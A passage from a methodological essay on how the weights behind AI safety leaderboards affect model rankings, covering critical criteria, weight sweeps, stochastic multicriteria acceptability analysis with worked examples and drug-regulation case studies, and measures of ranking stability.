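The critical criterion is the one whose weight has to change least to alter first place. Here it is jailbreak robustness, whose weight would have to fall by 0.059. A criterion can be very important to the evaluator without being critical. Safety alignment, for example, would matter to almost anyone who reads a safety leaderboard, but the four leading models all score between 93.2 and 97.4 on it, and GPT-5 loses first place only when safety alignment makes up more than half the total weight.

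The same idea works for any pair of models, and for scores as well as weights. Triantaphyllou and Sánchez give a method for testing both in *A sensitivity analysis approach for some deterministic multi-criteria decision-making methods* (1997). At equal weights, each point on one criterion adds a ninth of a point to the combined score, so Gemini 3 would need 11.1 more points on one criterion to match GPT-5.

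The size of a weight change can be absolute (a fall of 0.059) or relative to the starting weight (a fall of 53%). Both measures give the same critical criterion when all the weights start equal, but they can give different ones when the weights start unequal. This happens in *StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026), which tested seven models as AI agents running a simulated online clothing store. Its combined score gives a weight of 0.7 to business (growth in the store's net assets), 0.2 to reliability (shipping on time and handling returns) and 0.1 to continuity (turning up for every working period).

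The fifth-placed model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, has a business score of 0.440 and a reliability score of 0.719. GPT-5.6 Sol, in sixth place, has 0.398 and 0.799. Both have a perfect score on continuity. They swap places at these weights:

| Weight changed | Starting weight | Tie weight | Absolute change | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 0.7 | 0.559 | −0.141 | −20% |
| Reliability | 0.2 | 0.315 | +0.115 | +57% |

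For this pair, reliability is the critical criterion by the absolute measure, and business is the critical criterion by the relative one. Both measures are valid. The absolute change is the share of the total weight that has to move, while the relative change is how far off the evaluator's weight would have to be, as a proportion of that weight. Relative changes tend to make small weights look safe, since doubling a weight of 0.02 moves very little, and they are undefined for a criterion whose weight starts at zero. Publishing the tie weight itself is best, because readers can then judge directly whether 0.315 is a reasonable weight for reliability.

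Raghuvanshi and colleagues tested two alternatives to their own weights. The first gave 0.5 to business, 0.4 to reliability and 0.1 to continuity, and the second counted only business. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol swapped places under the first set, and no other model changed rank. Raghuvanshi and colleagues took the extra weight for reliability entirely from business, so the two models tie at a reliability weight of 0.310. If they had rescaled continuity too, the tie would be at 0.315. This choice makes little difference here, but it could matter more if the third criterion had a larger weight and the two models differed on it.

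They describe the ranking as essentially stable, but their component scores show that no choice of weights can reverse the order of 20 of the 21 pairs, because one model in each dominates the other. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has the highest scores on business and reliability and ties with every other model on continuity, so it ranks first unless continuity gets all the weight. Checking for dominance before running the sweep would have left only one pair to test.

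### Sweeps over a handful of values

Many evaluators sweep a weight by recomputing the ranking at a few chosen values. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SKILL-USE*, did this for a benchmark of how well AI agents follow "skills", documents that tell an agent how to carry out a certain kind of task. One criterion, compliance, measures whether the agent takes the prescribed steps. Another, boundary, measures whether it avoids forbidden operations. The combined score for a task is

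$$g\,[\alpha C + (1-\alpha)B],$$

where $C$ is compliance, $B$ is boundary and $g$ is 1 if the agent opened the skill document and 0 if it didn't. The default $\alpha$ is 0.7, and Han and colleagues also tried 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. They tested eight models in two harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. GPT-5.5 came first in Claude Code and Claude Opus 4.8 came first in Codex at all four values.

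For $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.75, the whole order stayed the same in both harnesses. At 0.25, it also stayed the same in Codex, but two neighbouring pairs swapped in Claude Code, which lowered Kendall's tau to 0.86. Han and colleagues reasonably conclude that 0.7 is not a fragile choice. But at $\alpha = 0.5$, the two models in each of those pairs have equal scores to three decimals, so equal weights are almost exactly at both pairs' tie weights.

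Each model's average score is linear in $\alpha$, so its results at two values determine its score at every other value. Extending the published figures to 0 and 1 shows that both leaders stay in first place throughout. In Codex, however, GPT-5.5 passes Claude Opus 4.7 for second place when $\alpha$ falls below about 0.19, a swap that doesn't show up at the four values.

The sweep also does not vary $g$, although $g$ has a large effect on the ranking. In Claude Code, DeepSeek-V4-Pro opened the right document in only 32% of runs and averaged a combined score of 0.250. In the runs where it opened the document, it averaged 0.621, close to GPT-5.5's 0.654. Most of the gap between the two models therefore comes from a part of the formula that $\alpha$ cannot change. Switching the harness changed which model ranked first, while no value of $\alpha$ did.

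The spacing of the tested weights matters too. In *LivingArena* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2026), ten models take turns writing test questions for each other and answering them. Chen and colleagues rescaled each model's questioning and answering scores to run from 0 to 1, then gave questioning a weight of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. GPT-5.5, which was best at both, came first at all five weights.

Their list of the top five models changes when the weight on questioning rises from 0 to 0.25, then stays the same up to 1. DeepSeek-V4-Flash falls from second to fifth in that first step. Based on the published scores, the three models that pass it draw level at weights of about 0.01, 0.11 and 0.24. It therefore loses second place at about 0.01, but the sweep shows only that this happens somewhere between 0 and 0.25.

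Rankings change more below the top five. Claude-Opus-4.6 is sixth at answering but last at questioning, because the judges rejected 30% of the questions it wrote. Raising the questioning weight from 0 to 1 reverses the order of 10 of the 45 model pairs, and six of those reversals involve only models outside the top five. Chen and colleagues say that local positions change while the broad order holds, but their top-five list doesn't show most of those changes.

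The top model stayed the same in all three benchmarks. In *StoreBench* and *LivingArena*, this was because one model was best, or tied for best, on every criterion. Models that score higher on safety often score lower on helpfulness, as in the aiXamine data, so these results are weak evidence that a combined safety and helpfulness ranking would be equally stable.

### What happens when several weights change

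People who disagree about weights usually disagree about more than one. Someone who thinks a leaderboard rewards too much caution would probably both lower the jailbreak weight and raise the over-refusal weight. In the nine-criterion example, shifting 0.047 from jailbreak robustness to over-refusal, which makes their weights 0.064 and 0.158, is enough to bring Gemini 3 level with GPT-5. According to the table of single changes, GPT-5 would stay ahead if only one of the two weights moved to its new value.

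Gemini 3 trails by 1.23 points at equal weights. Moving weight from a criterion where it is 19.9 points behind to one where it is 6.5 points ahead gains it 26.4 points per unit of weight moved, so it ties after a shift of $1.23/26.4 = 0.047$. If the weight moves from jailbreak robustness to fairness, a shift of 0.044 is enough.

If all nine weights can change, much smaller adjustments suffice. Let $d_j$ be the current leader's score on criterion $j$ minus a rival's score. The worst case for the leader is that every weight falls by a fraction $p$ where $d_j$ is positive and rises by the same fraction where it is negative. The lead then shrinks from $\sum_j w_j d_j$ to $\sum_j w_j d_j - p\sum_j w_j|d_j|$, and it reaches zero at

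$$p^* = \frac{\sum_j w_j d_j}{\sum_j w_j |d_j|}.$$

Rescaling the new weights to sum to 1 changes the size of a lead but not which model is ahead, so it doesn't affect this result.

For GPT-5 and Gemini 3, $p^*$ is $1.23/6.14$, or 20%. After rescaling, five of the weights are 0.091 and the other four are 0.136. Hardly anyone would say these reflect different priorities from nine weights of 0.111. An evaluator who moved each weight up and down by 50%, one at a time, would still find GPT-5 first in every run and might report that its lead holds for errors of up to 50% in any weight. That report would be badly misleading if all the weights could be wrong at once. The 20% figure is a worst case, since it needs all nine changes to go against GPT-5, and random errors would partly cancel out. Calculating $p^*$ takes one line of arithmetic per rival, so there is little reason to leave it out of a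 one-at-a-time test.

Changing one weight at a time can also miss a possible winner. DeepSeek-R1 doesn't come first in any of the nine sweeps, because for each criterion some other model scores at least as high on it and averages higher on the rest. But with weights of 0.65 on code security, 0.35 on privacy and zero on the other criteria, DeepSeek-R1 leads with 79.8 points, ahead of GPT-4o with 79.4 and GPT-120B with 79.0. A company that wants an assistant to write code that handles customer records might care mainly about those two criteria.

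### How much of the weight space the test reaches

In *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010), Saltelli and Annoni argued against changing one input at a time in mathematical modelling of all kinds. Researchers often do this by setting every input to a central value and then moving each in turn.

If each input is scaled to run from −1 to 1, the possible combinations form a cube with the central values in the middle. Changing one input while holding the others at their central values gives points at most 1 unit from the centre, so every tested point lies inside the ball that just touches the cube's faces. With two inputs, the ball is a circle that fills 79% of a square. With three, it fills 52% of the cube. With ten, it fills only 0.25%, because most of the volume of a ten-dimensional cube is near the corners, where several inputs are far from their central values at once.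 Saltelli (2016) therefore says that such a test leaves 99.75% of the combinations unexplored, and compares this to total blindness about how the model behaves. Even 0.25% overstates the coverage, since the tested points lie on ten lines inside the ball and lines have no volume.

The argument only partly applies to weights that sum to 1, because they don't form a cube. With nine criteria, the largest ball that fits around the equal-weight point also fills only a small part of the weight space, about 0.2%, but a one-at-a-time test goes outside that ball. Lowering one weight to zero reaches the ball's surface, while raising one weight to 1 reaches a corner of the weight space, eight times as far from the centre. Varying each of the nine weights in turn therefore reaches all nine corners, whereas the same kind of test never reaches the corners of a cube. It misses the space between the corners,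 where two or more weights are large together. The weights that rank DeepSeek-R1 first are in that space, on the edge between the code security and privacy corners.

"Blindness" is also too strong a word for a weighted sum, because anyone with the criterion scores can calculate the ranking at any weights. Saltelli was writing about models whose inputs may interact, so their behaviour at an untested point can be surprising. By the corner rule, GPT-5 is also first under every mixture of the weight vectors at which the sweeps put it first. But an evaluator who looks only at the nine sweeps won't know which other weight vectors would produce a different winner, or how common they are.

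As a remedy, Saltelli recommends spreading the test points as evenly as possible over all the combinations. *Simulation techniques for the sensitivity analysis of multi-criteria decision models* (1997) takes a similar approach to weights, using simulation to change them all at the same time.

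## Sampling the whole weight space

Random sampling can estimate the share of the weight space in which each model ranks first, which the nine sweeps could not show. The evaluator draws thousands of weight vectors, ranks the models under each one, and counts how often each model gets each rank. The standard form of this method is stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA).

Most methods for choosing between options start from the weights and work out the best option. *SMAA* (Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen, 1998) instead works out which weights would make each option the best. The method was meant for groups whose members had not stated their preferences. Such a group can look at the weights that favor each option and discuss whether anyone holds them.

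The 1998 method covered only first place. In *SMAA-2* (2001), Lahdelma and Salminen extended it to every rank, because an option can come first under many extreme weights without having broad support. Including every rank also helps identify compromise options, which seldom come first but usually come close.

### The four indices

Let $f(w)$ be the distribution from which the evaluator draws the weights, and let $W_i^r$ be the set of weight vectors that give model $i$ rank $r$. The rank acceptability index is the share of the distribution that falls in this set:

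$$b_i^r = \int_{W_i^r} f(w)\,dw.$$

If the distribution is uniform, the index is the fraction of the weight space in which model $i$ has rank $r$. Each model's indices sum to 1 across the ranks. If there are no ties, the indices for each rank also sum to 1 across the models.

The central weight vector is the average of the weight vectors that put a model first:

$$w_i^c = \frac{1}{b_i^1}\int_{W_i^1} w\,f(w)\,dw.$$

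Tervonen's 2007 thesis, *New directions in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis*, describes an option's central weight vector as the preferences of a typical person who supports that option. A model that never ranks first has no central weight vector.

The pairwise winning index is the share of draws in which model $i$ has a higher combined score than model $k$:

$$p_{ik} = \int_{S_i(w) > S_k(w)} f(w)\,dw.$$

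Dias and Vetschera, in *On generating utility functions in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis*, credit Kadziński and Tervonen with proposing it in 2013. It depends only on the two models compared, whereas the rank acceptability indices change when other models are added or removed.

The confidence factor matters when the scores themselves are uncertain. It fixes the weights at a model's central weight vector, lets only the scores vary, and gives the probability that the model still comes first:

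$$c_i = P\big(S_i(w_i^c) \ge S_k(w_i^c) \text{ for every } k\big).$$

If the scores are exact, every model that ranks first under some weights has a confidence factor of 1. This follows from the corner rule, since the model's central weight vector is a mixture of weight vectors under which it leads. With noisy scores, the confidence factor can be much lower. In the six-model example, GPT-5 leads Claude-4.5 by 1.1 points at GPT-5's central weight vector. If the error in that gap were normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, GPT-5 would stay ahead of Claude-4.5 in only 86% of cases, so its confidence factor could be at most 0.86.

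### Drawing and counting

The calculation takes five steps:

1. Draw a weight vector. For a uniform distribution, draw a random number $U_j$ between 0 and 1 for each criterion, compute $E_j = -\ln U_j$, and divide each $E_j$ by the sum of them all.
2. If the scores are uncertain, draw a score for every model on every criterion. Otherwise use the published scores.
3. Compute the combined scores and rank the models.
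4. Add one to each model's count for the rank it received and, for each pair, one to the count of the model that came out ahead. Add the weight vector to a running total for the model in first place.
5. After $N$ draws, divide the counts by $N$ and divide each running total by the number of times that model came first.

For example, suppose the two random numbers are 0.40 for jailbreak robustness and 0.55 for over-refusal. Their negative logarithms are 0.916 and 0.598, which give weights of 0.605 and 0.395. Claude-4.5 then leads with 92.1 points, ahead of Qwen3.5-27B with 91.6 and GPT-5 with 89.3. The evaluator adds one to Claude-4.5's count of first places and (0.605, 0.395) to its running total of weights.

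Step 5 is easy to get wrong. Tervonen's formula for the central weight vector is correct, but the description of the algorithm in the same thesis divides the running total by the number of all draws, so the weights sum to the model's share of first places instead of 1. To catch this and several other bugs, one can multiply each model's central weight vector by its share of first places and add up the results. The total must equal the average of all the weights drawn, which is $1/n$ for each criterion under a uniform distribution.

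Another common mistake is to leave out the logarithm in step 1 and divide uniform random numbers by their sum. The weights still add up to 1, but too many draws have nearly equal weights. Juhaeri, Amzal and colleagues (2013) used this shortcut in *Wave 2 Case Study Report*, a comparison of weight-loss drugs on five criteria. With five criteria, one criterion gets more than half of the total weight in 31% of draws that are uniform over the weight space, but in only 4% of draws made with the shortcut. In the six-model example, the shortcut raises Claude-4.5's share of first places from 0.327 to 0.477 and lowers Gemini 3's from 0.246 to 0.163.

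The method of cutting a stick at random points is also correct, and Tervonen uses it. Both correct methods are equally simple to program.

### How many draws are enough

A rank acceptability index estimated from $N$ independent draws has a 95% margin of error of about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{b(1-b)}{N}} \le \frac{0.98}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

Deniz and colleagues used 10,000 draws for aiXamine, which gives a margin of error of at most ±0.01. The same bound applies to pairwise winning indices. Cutting the margin to ±0.001 takes about a million draws, which is still practical, since ranking 121 models on nine criteria 10,000 times requires about 11 million multiplications plus the sorting.

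The main advantage of sampling over a grid is that the number of criteria does not appear in the formula. A grid of nine weights in steps of 0.1 has 43,758 combinations, and one in steps of 0.05 has 3.1 million.

Central weight vectors can need more draws, because each one averages only the draws that put its model first. Tervonen's formula divides the required number by the model's share of first places, so a margin of 0.01 for GPT-5 would take about 61,000 draws. That number is very cautious here, because all the weights that put GPT-5 first lie in a range only 0.157 wide, and 10,000 draws are enough to estimate their average to within about 0.002.

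If a model never comes first in 10,000 draws, the evaluator can be 95% confident that its share of first places is below 0.0003, but not that it is zero. In the earlier example that put DeepSeek-R1 first, code security and privacy shared all the weight. Under a uniform distribution, these two criteria together get more than 90% of the weight less than once in a million draws, so a run of 10,000 draws would almost certainly miss such weights.

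Linear programming is better than sampling for checking whether any weights put model $i$ first. A solver finds the weights $w$ that maximise $\delta$, subject to $S_i(w) \ge S_k(w) + \delta$ for every rival $k$. If the maximum $\delta$ is positive, those weights put model $i$ first outright.

### Drawing weights within limits

If the plausible set is smaller than the whole weight space, the draws have to stay inside it. Discarding draws that fall outside works for any limits, but it can be slow. For example, with nine criteria, only one uniform draw in 256 gives over-refusal at least half the weight, so 10,000 usable draws would take about 2.6 million attempts.

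An evaluator can set minimum weights without discarding any draws. If the minimums add up to $s$, the evaluator draws weights uniformly, multiplies them by $1-s$ and adds each criterion's minimum. Setting maximum weights does require discarding draws, though often not too many. If none of nine criteria may have a weight above 0.3, about half the draws can be kept.

Tervonen describes a study that set minimum weights when comparing elevator systems for an office building. Four of its six criteria measured passenger service through waiting and travel times, and these were very strongly correlated. The other two were cost and floor space. Sampling weights uniformly would have given passenger service two thirds of the total weight on average, so the researchers required cost and floor space to have weights of at least 0.1 each. That lowered the average for passenger service to 0.53. A leaderboard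 with eight safety criteria and one for over-refusal has a similar problem, and a minimum weight of 0.25 for over-refusal would raise its average weight from 0.11 to 0.33.

Weights are harder to sample when exchange rates between criteria are limited. An evaluator might decide that a jailbreak point is worth between one and three over-refusal points, and set similar limits for several other pairs of criteria. *Hit-And-Run enables efficient weight generation for simulation-based multiple criteria decision analysis* (Tervonen, van Valkenhoef and colleagues, 2013) recommends a method that works for any combination of linear limits. The method starts from one allowed weight vector and picks a random direction that keeps the sum of the weights at 1. It then finds how far it can move both ways along that direction before breaking a limit, jumps to a random point on that line segment, and repeats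 from there.

Each point depends on the last, so neighbouring points are too similar to count as independent. Tervonen and colleagues found that with $n$ criteria, keeping one point in every $(n-1)^3$ gives a uniform sample. With nine criteria that is one in 512, so 10,000 usable points take about five million jumps. Van Valkenhoef's R package *Stochastic Multi-Criteria Acceptability Analysis* calculates all four indices, and a companion package, hitandrun, draws the weights.

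It is risky to draw each weight from its own range and then rescale them all to sum to 1, because rescaling can push a weight out of its range. Juhaeri and colleagues gave weight loss a range of 0.5 to 1 and four other criteria lower ranges. After rescaling, the weight on weight loss could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.63.

### Results for the six models

With two criteria and exact scores, the tie weights give the indices exactly, so no simulation is needed. GPT-5 ranks first at weights from 0.246 to 0.403, so its share of first places under a uniform distribution is 0.157, the length of that interval. A simulation of 10,000 draws would usually come within 0.01 of each share in the table and within 0.04 of each average rank.

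| Model | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5 | 0.327 | 0.373 | 0.096 | 0.013 | 0.192 | 0 | 2.37 |
| GPT-5 | 0.157 | 0.171 | 0.649 | 0.023 | 0 | 0 | 2.54 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.270 | 0.258 | 0.135 | 0.088 | 0.013 | 0.235 | 3.02 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.246 | 0.054 | 0.036 | 0.341 | 0.322 | 0 | 3.44 |
| Grok 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.023 | 0.521 | 0.456 | 0 | 4.43 |
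| GPT-4o | 0 | 0.143 | 0.061 | 0.014 | 0.017 | 0.765 | 5.20 |

GPT-5 is the kind of compromise candidate that *SMAA-2* was meant to find. Of the four models that can rank first, it does so least often, but it ranks in the top three under 98% of weights and never falls below fourth. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first much more often but ranks last under 24% of weights. Someone choosing one model for users with very different priorities could reasonably prefer GPT-5.

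Claude-4.5 has the largest share of first places and the best average rank. It also ranks above each of the other five models under most weights, with pairwise winning indices from 0.60 against GPT-5 to 0.81 against Grok 4. But its share of first places depends on which other models are compared. If GPT-5 were removed, Claude-4.5's share would rise from 0.33 to 0.43 and Gemini 3's from 0.25 to 0.30, while Claude-4.5's pairwise index against Gemini 3 would stay at 0.70.

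The central weights show what a typical supporter of each possible leader would have to believe. The last column converts them into exchange rates.

| Model | Central safety weight | Over-refusal points that one jailbreak point is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 0.123 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5 | 0.325 | 0.48 |
| Claude-4.5 | 0.566 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.865 | 6.4 |

A buyer who can't settle on one weight may still be able to reject some of these. Anyone who finds it absurd to refuse six more of every hundred harmless test requests in order to withstand one more of every hundred test jailbreaks has a reason to be wary of choosing Qwen3.5-27B. That reason isn't conclusive, because Qwen3.5-27B takes the lead once a jailbreak point is worth 2.7 over-refusal points. The central weight is an average, so when there are only two criteria, the evaluator should publish the tie weights next to it.

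Restricting the weights can change which model comes first most often. If safety must count at least as much as helpfulness, $w$ lies between 0.5 and 1, and only two models can come first. Qwen3.5-27B then comes first in 54.1% of draws and Claude-4.5 in 45.9%, whereas Claude-4.5 comes first most often over the whole weight space.

Pelegrina and Pelissari (2026), in *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking*, describe two ways to turn the indices into a single order. One sorts the models by average rank, which gives the order in the first table. The other gives each model a different rank, chosen to maximize the sum of the corresponding acceptability indices. For the six models, the second method puts Qwen3.5-27B first and Claude-4.5 second, because Claude-4.5 comes second even more often than it comes first. Yet Claude-4.5 beats Qwen3.5-27B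 under 73% of weights and has more first places. Publishing only the final order hides this disagreement.

### Weighing the benefits and harms of drugs

Drug regulators have to weigh a drug's benefits against its harms, a problem similar to combining helpfulness and safety scores. A placebo, like a model that refuses everything, is safe but useless. IMI PROTECT, the European medicines project whose four sets of weights came up earlier, tested SMAA on rimonabant, a weight-loss drug that reached the European market in 2006. The European Commission withdrew the drug's authorisation in January 2009 after new data on its side effects.

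In *Wave 1 Case Study Report* (2011), Juhaeri, Mt-Isa and colleagues compared rimonabant with a placebo using several methods, including SMAA and a weighted sum with fixed weights. They thought it was often unrealistic to ask people for exact weights, and that the answers would depend on who took part. SMAA let them use an order of importance instead, which they expected to be easier to obtain and reproduce. They also liked that SMAA accounts for the statistical uncertainty of clinical trials, whereas the fixed-weight method used a single value for each result.

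Juhaeri, Mt-Isa and colleagues complained mainly that their software, JSMAA, could not handle all 13 benefits and 34 harms listed in the official assessment, so they merged the harms into ten groups. They present this as a technical limitation, but it can also shift the balance between benefit and harm without anyone deciding that it should. If every weight vector is equally likely, the harms get 72% of the total weight on average when all 34 are listed separately, but 43% when they are merged into ten groups.

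The second round added two other drugs, sibutramine and orlistat, and reduced the list to two benefits and three harms. The team wrote its own code and ran 50,000 simulations for each set of weights:

| Information about the weights | Sibutramine first | Rimonabant first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 30% |
| A range for each weight | 82% | 18% |
| An order of importance | 82% | 18% |
| Fixed weights | 83% | 17% |

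The 74% quoted earlier for the first row comes from the project's web summary. Simulation error is below half a percentage point at 50,000 draws, too small to explain the gap, so the inputs or the code must have differed between the two runs. The web summary also describes the fixed weights as elicited from stakeholders, whereas Juhaeri and colleagues call them hypothetical. The 66% figure isn't the share of the weight space, because it comes from the shortcut that draws too many nearly equal weights.

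Juhaeri and colleagues pointed out that the shares don't show how large the differences between the drugs are. The same is true of language models. Claude-4.5 beats Qwen3.5-27B under 73% of weights and Gemini 3 under 70%, but its average lead across all weights is 0.85 points over Qwen3.5-27B and 8.05 points over Gemini 3. To show the size of the differences, the PROTECT team also plotted the distribution of each drug's combined score and of the gaps between drugs. An SMAA program already calculates these scores in step 3, so saving them takes almost no extra work.

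Rimonabant and sibutramine, the two drugs that did best in the simulations, both left the market, either before the simulations or after them. Regulators recommended withdrawing rimonabant because of depression and sibutramine because of cardiovascular risk. Juhaeri and colleagues stress that their analysis was a demonstration with a reduced list of criteria. Still, if the trials underestimated a harm, trying more weights could not have corrected the result. A leaderboard has the same problem if its jailbreak test leaves out an important kind of attack.

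The team considered SMAA and the fixed-weight method the most suitable of the tools it tried. But it acknowledged in PROTECT's *What are the lessons learned?* that it was still unclear how rimonabant's benefits and harms would balance in a large population. It suggested that counting the people affected might be more suitable for that question, although such counts can't combine several benefits and harms into one result.

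### Why an acceptability index is not the probability that a model is best

SMAA results are harder to interpret than PROTECT's *SMAA (Stochastic Multi-attribute Acceptability Analysis)* suggested when it called them simple to interpret and recommended the method for further appraisal. People often read a first-place index of 0.327 as a 33% probability that Claude-4.5 is the best model, and the wording of many papers encourages this reading. Pelegrina and Pelissari, for instance, define the index as the probability that an option attains a certain rank. That definition is correct if it means the probability under the distribution that the analyst chose, but wrong as a statement about the model or any particular user.

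If the scores are exact, Claude-4.5 is certain to rank first for a hospital that has settled on a safety weight of 0.6, and certain not to for a user with a weight of 0.2. The chance that Claude-4.5 is best is therefore 100% for the hospital and 0% for the user, not 33% for either.

The index needn't match the share of users for whom a model is best, either. In the earlier example of users split between safety weights of 0.1 and 0.9, Claude-4.5 has the highest index under uniform weights but isn't the best model for any of them.

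Changing the units makes the problem even clearer. Some evaluators rescale each criterion so that the worst model gets 0 and the best gets 100. The models' behavior stays the same, but a weight of 0.5 now represents a different exchange rate between the criteria. The table shows how the shares of first places change when the evaluator draws uniform weights each time.

| Scores used | Gemini 3 | GPT-5 | Claude-4.5 | Qwen3.5-27B |
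|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published scores | 0.246 | 0.157 | 0.327 | 0.270 |
| Rescaled from 0 to 100 | 0.515 | 0.172 | 0.211 | 0.102 |
| Rescaled after removing GPT-4o | 0.392 | 0.179 | 0.271 | 0.158 |

Rescaling each score to the range of the data moves Gemini 3 from third to first and gives it more than half of all first places. The six models' jailbreak scores span 48.1 points and their over-refusal scores only 14.8, so rescaling makes each over-refusal point count for 3.25 times as much relative to a jailbreak point. Removing GPT-4o, which never ranks first, then cuts Gemini 3's share of first places by almost a quarter, because GPT-4o had the lowest jailbreak score and set the bottom of that scale. Tervonen warns about this effect and advises against arbitrary scaling, but JSMAA sets its scales automatically from the range of the data.

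A second IMI PROTECT study shows how easily two kinds of probability can be confused. It compared the antibiotic telithromycin with other treatments for flare-ups of chronic bronchitis. Telithromycin came first in 25% of simulations with weights the team had assigned, and in 22% when the team drew the weights uniformly as well. The team described both figures as probabilities that telithromycin ranks first or has the better balance of benefits and harms.

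That description fits the 25% figure, because the weights were fixed and only the clinical results varied, drawn from the team's statistical model fitted to the trial data. The figure is the probability, under that model, that telithromycin is the better choice for someone with those weights. The 22% figure also averages over weights that the team had no evidence anyone held. More trial data would eventually push the 25% figure towards 0% or 100%, but the 22% figure could stay the same however much data was collected, if people with different priorities ought to choose different drugs.

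An index can be a probability if the distribution of weights comes from real people. If an evaluator surveys a representative sample of users and Claude-4.5 ranks first under the weights of 33% of them, there is about a 33% chance that it ranks first for a randomly chosen user. Without such a survey, an accurate description is that Claude-4.5 ranks first for 33% of uniformly drawn weights, using the published scores for jailbreak robustness and over-refusal.

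## Measuring the stability of the whole order

Rank acceptability indices describe one model at a time. They show that Claude-4.5 ranks first under 33% of weights, but not how often other weights would reproduce an evaluator's full published ranking or come close to it. To measure this, the evaluator has to look at complete rankings.

### Ranking regions

With two criteria, the tie weights divide the range of possible weights into intervals, and the order of the models stays the same within each interval. The six-model example has 14 tie weights and so 15 intervals, each with a different order. Six models can be ordered in 720 ways, so no choice of weights produces the other 705 orders.

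With more criteria, models $i$ and $k$ tie wherever

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j(x_{ij} - x_{kj}) = 0.$$

This equation describes a flat boundary, which is a line across the triangle for three criteria and a plane for four. Model $i$ ranks higher on one side and model $k$ on the other. The boundaries for all the pairs divide the weight space into ranking regions. Asudeh, Jagadish and colleagues (2018), in *On Obtaining Stable Rankings*, proved that each order the weights can produce has exactly one region. By the corner rule, the region is convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its own weight vectors.

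To find the region for a given order, it is enough to compare neighbours in the list. If the first model beats the second and the second beats the third, the first must also beat the third. The order at equal weights therefore needs only five conditions on the jailbreak weight $w$, not 15:

| Neighbours in the equal-weights order | Condition on $w$ |
|---|---|
| Claude-4.5 above Qwen3.5-27B | below 0.730 |
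| Qwen3.5-27B above GPT-5 | above 0.472 |
| GPT-5 above Gemini 3 | above 0.246 |
| Gemini 3 above Grok 4 | below 0.678 |
| Grok 4 above GPT-4o | above 0.219 |

All five hold between 0.472 and 0.678, so that interval is the region.

### Exact stability

Asudeh and colleagues define the stability of a ranking as the share of the weight space, by volume, that produces it. Later work calls this exact stability. With two criteria, volume is length, so the equal-weights order has an exact stability of 0.678 − 0.472 = 0.206. If the evaluator accepts only some weights, stability is the share of those weights that produces the ranking. For example, the equal-weights order holds for 64% of the weights between 0.4 and 0.6.

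Readers who care only about the top $k$ models can use one of two looser versions of the measure. One requires the same $k$ models in any order, and the other requires them in the same order. In the example, the same three models fill the top three places at every $w$ above 0.336, which gives a stability of 0.664. They keep their equal-weights order only from 0.472 to 0.730, which gives a stability of 0.258. With $k = 1$, both versions equal the leader's share of first places.

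A serious weakness of exact stability is that every change to the order counts the same. As $w$ rises from 0.5, the first change comes at 0.678, when Gemini 3 and Grok 4 swap fourth and fifth place. That swap ends the region, just as Claude-4.5 losing the lead would.

Exact stability tends to be lower for longer lists because they contain more near-ties. In the nine-criterion ranking that Deniz and colleagues publish, third and fourth place are almost tied, so small random changes to the weights would reverse their order about half the time. Ten independent pairs like that would bring exact stability below 0.001 even if the rest of the order stayed fixed. Asudeh and colleagues saw the effect in a catalogue of diamonds scored on two attributes, where the equal-weights order had a stability of around 0.01 for 100 diamonds and less than a millionth for 100,000. A difference in exact stability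 between two leaderboards of different lengths therefore mostly reflects the difference in length.

Campbell and Moskovitch (2026), in *Local Stability of Rankings*, argue that some swaps are reasonable where many items have similar quality. They treat stability as a property of each item rather than of the whole list, and they change the item's data, not the weights. They cite the US National Research Council's ranking of doctoral programmes, which gave each university a range of ranks.

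### Giving credit for similar rankings

Chen and Jagadish (2026), in *The General Stability of Ranking*, keep the focus on the whole list but give partial credit for rankings that resemble the published one. The user first chooses a distance $d$ between rankings, which is zero for identical rankings and larger for those that differ in ways the user cares about. A ranking at distance $d$ from the published ranking $r_0$ gets credit $e^{-d}$. General stability is the average credit over the weight space:

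$$G(r_0) = \sum_r V(r)\,e^{-d(r_0,\,r)},$$

where $V(r)$ is the share of the space taken up by the region for ranking $r$. If every different ranking is infinitely far away, only $r_0$ gets credit and the formula gives exact stability.

Their example has four possible rankings, $r_0$ to $r_3$, which take up 20%, 30%, 30% and 20% of the space. Both $r_0$ and $r_3$ therefore have an exact stability of 0.2. But the two rankings that fill the other 60% are at distance 1 from $r_0$ and distance 4 from $r_3$, while $r_0$ and $r_3$ are at distance 5 from each other. The general stabilities are

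$$G(r_0) = 0.2 + 0.6e^{-1} + 0.2e^{-5} = 0.4221,$$
$$G(r_3) = 0.2 + 0.6e^{-4} + 0.2e^{-5} = 0.2123.$$

Someone who publishes $r_0$ can expect most other weights to give a similar table. Someone who publishes $r_3$ can't.

An evaluator who already runs SMAA can estimate general stability by also computing the credit for each draw and averaging. This usually takes fewer draws than estimating exact stability, because a draw counts toward exact stability only if the whole order matches. An order with exact stability $p$ takes $1/p$ draws on average to appear. Chen and Jagadish drew two million weight vectors for a list of 30 universities scored on eight attributes, and ten of them reproduced the equal-weights order.

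### Choosing a distance for the decision

The distance used to compare rankings should depend on how the ranking will be used. The table shows how stable the equal-weights order of the six models is for several decisions, with uniformly distributed weights.

| Decision | Credit given to another ranking | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Choose one model | Full if the leader is the same | 0.327 |
| Shortlist three, no substitutes allowed | Full if the same three are on top | 0.664 |
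| Shortlist three, substitutes acceptable | The share of the three that remain on top | 0.812 |
| Try out three, then buy the leader | Full if shortlist and leader are the same, half if only the shortlist is | 0.495 |
| Publish a table that people read from the top | $e^{-1/k}$, where $k$ is the first place that differs | 0.536 |
| Publish a table in which every pair matters | $e^{-s}$, where $s$ is the number of swapped pairs | 0.299 |
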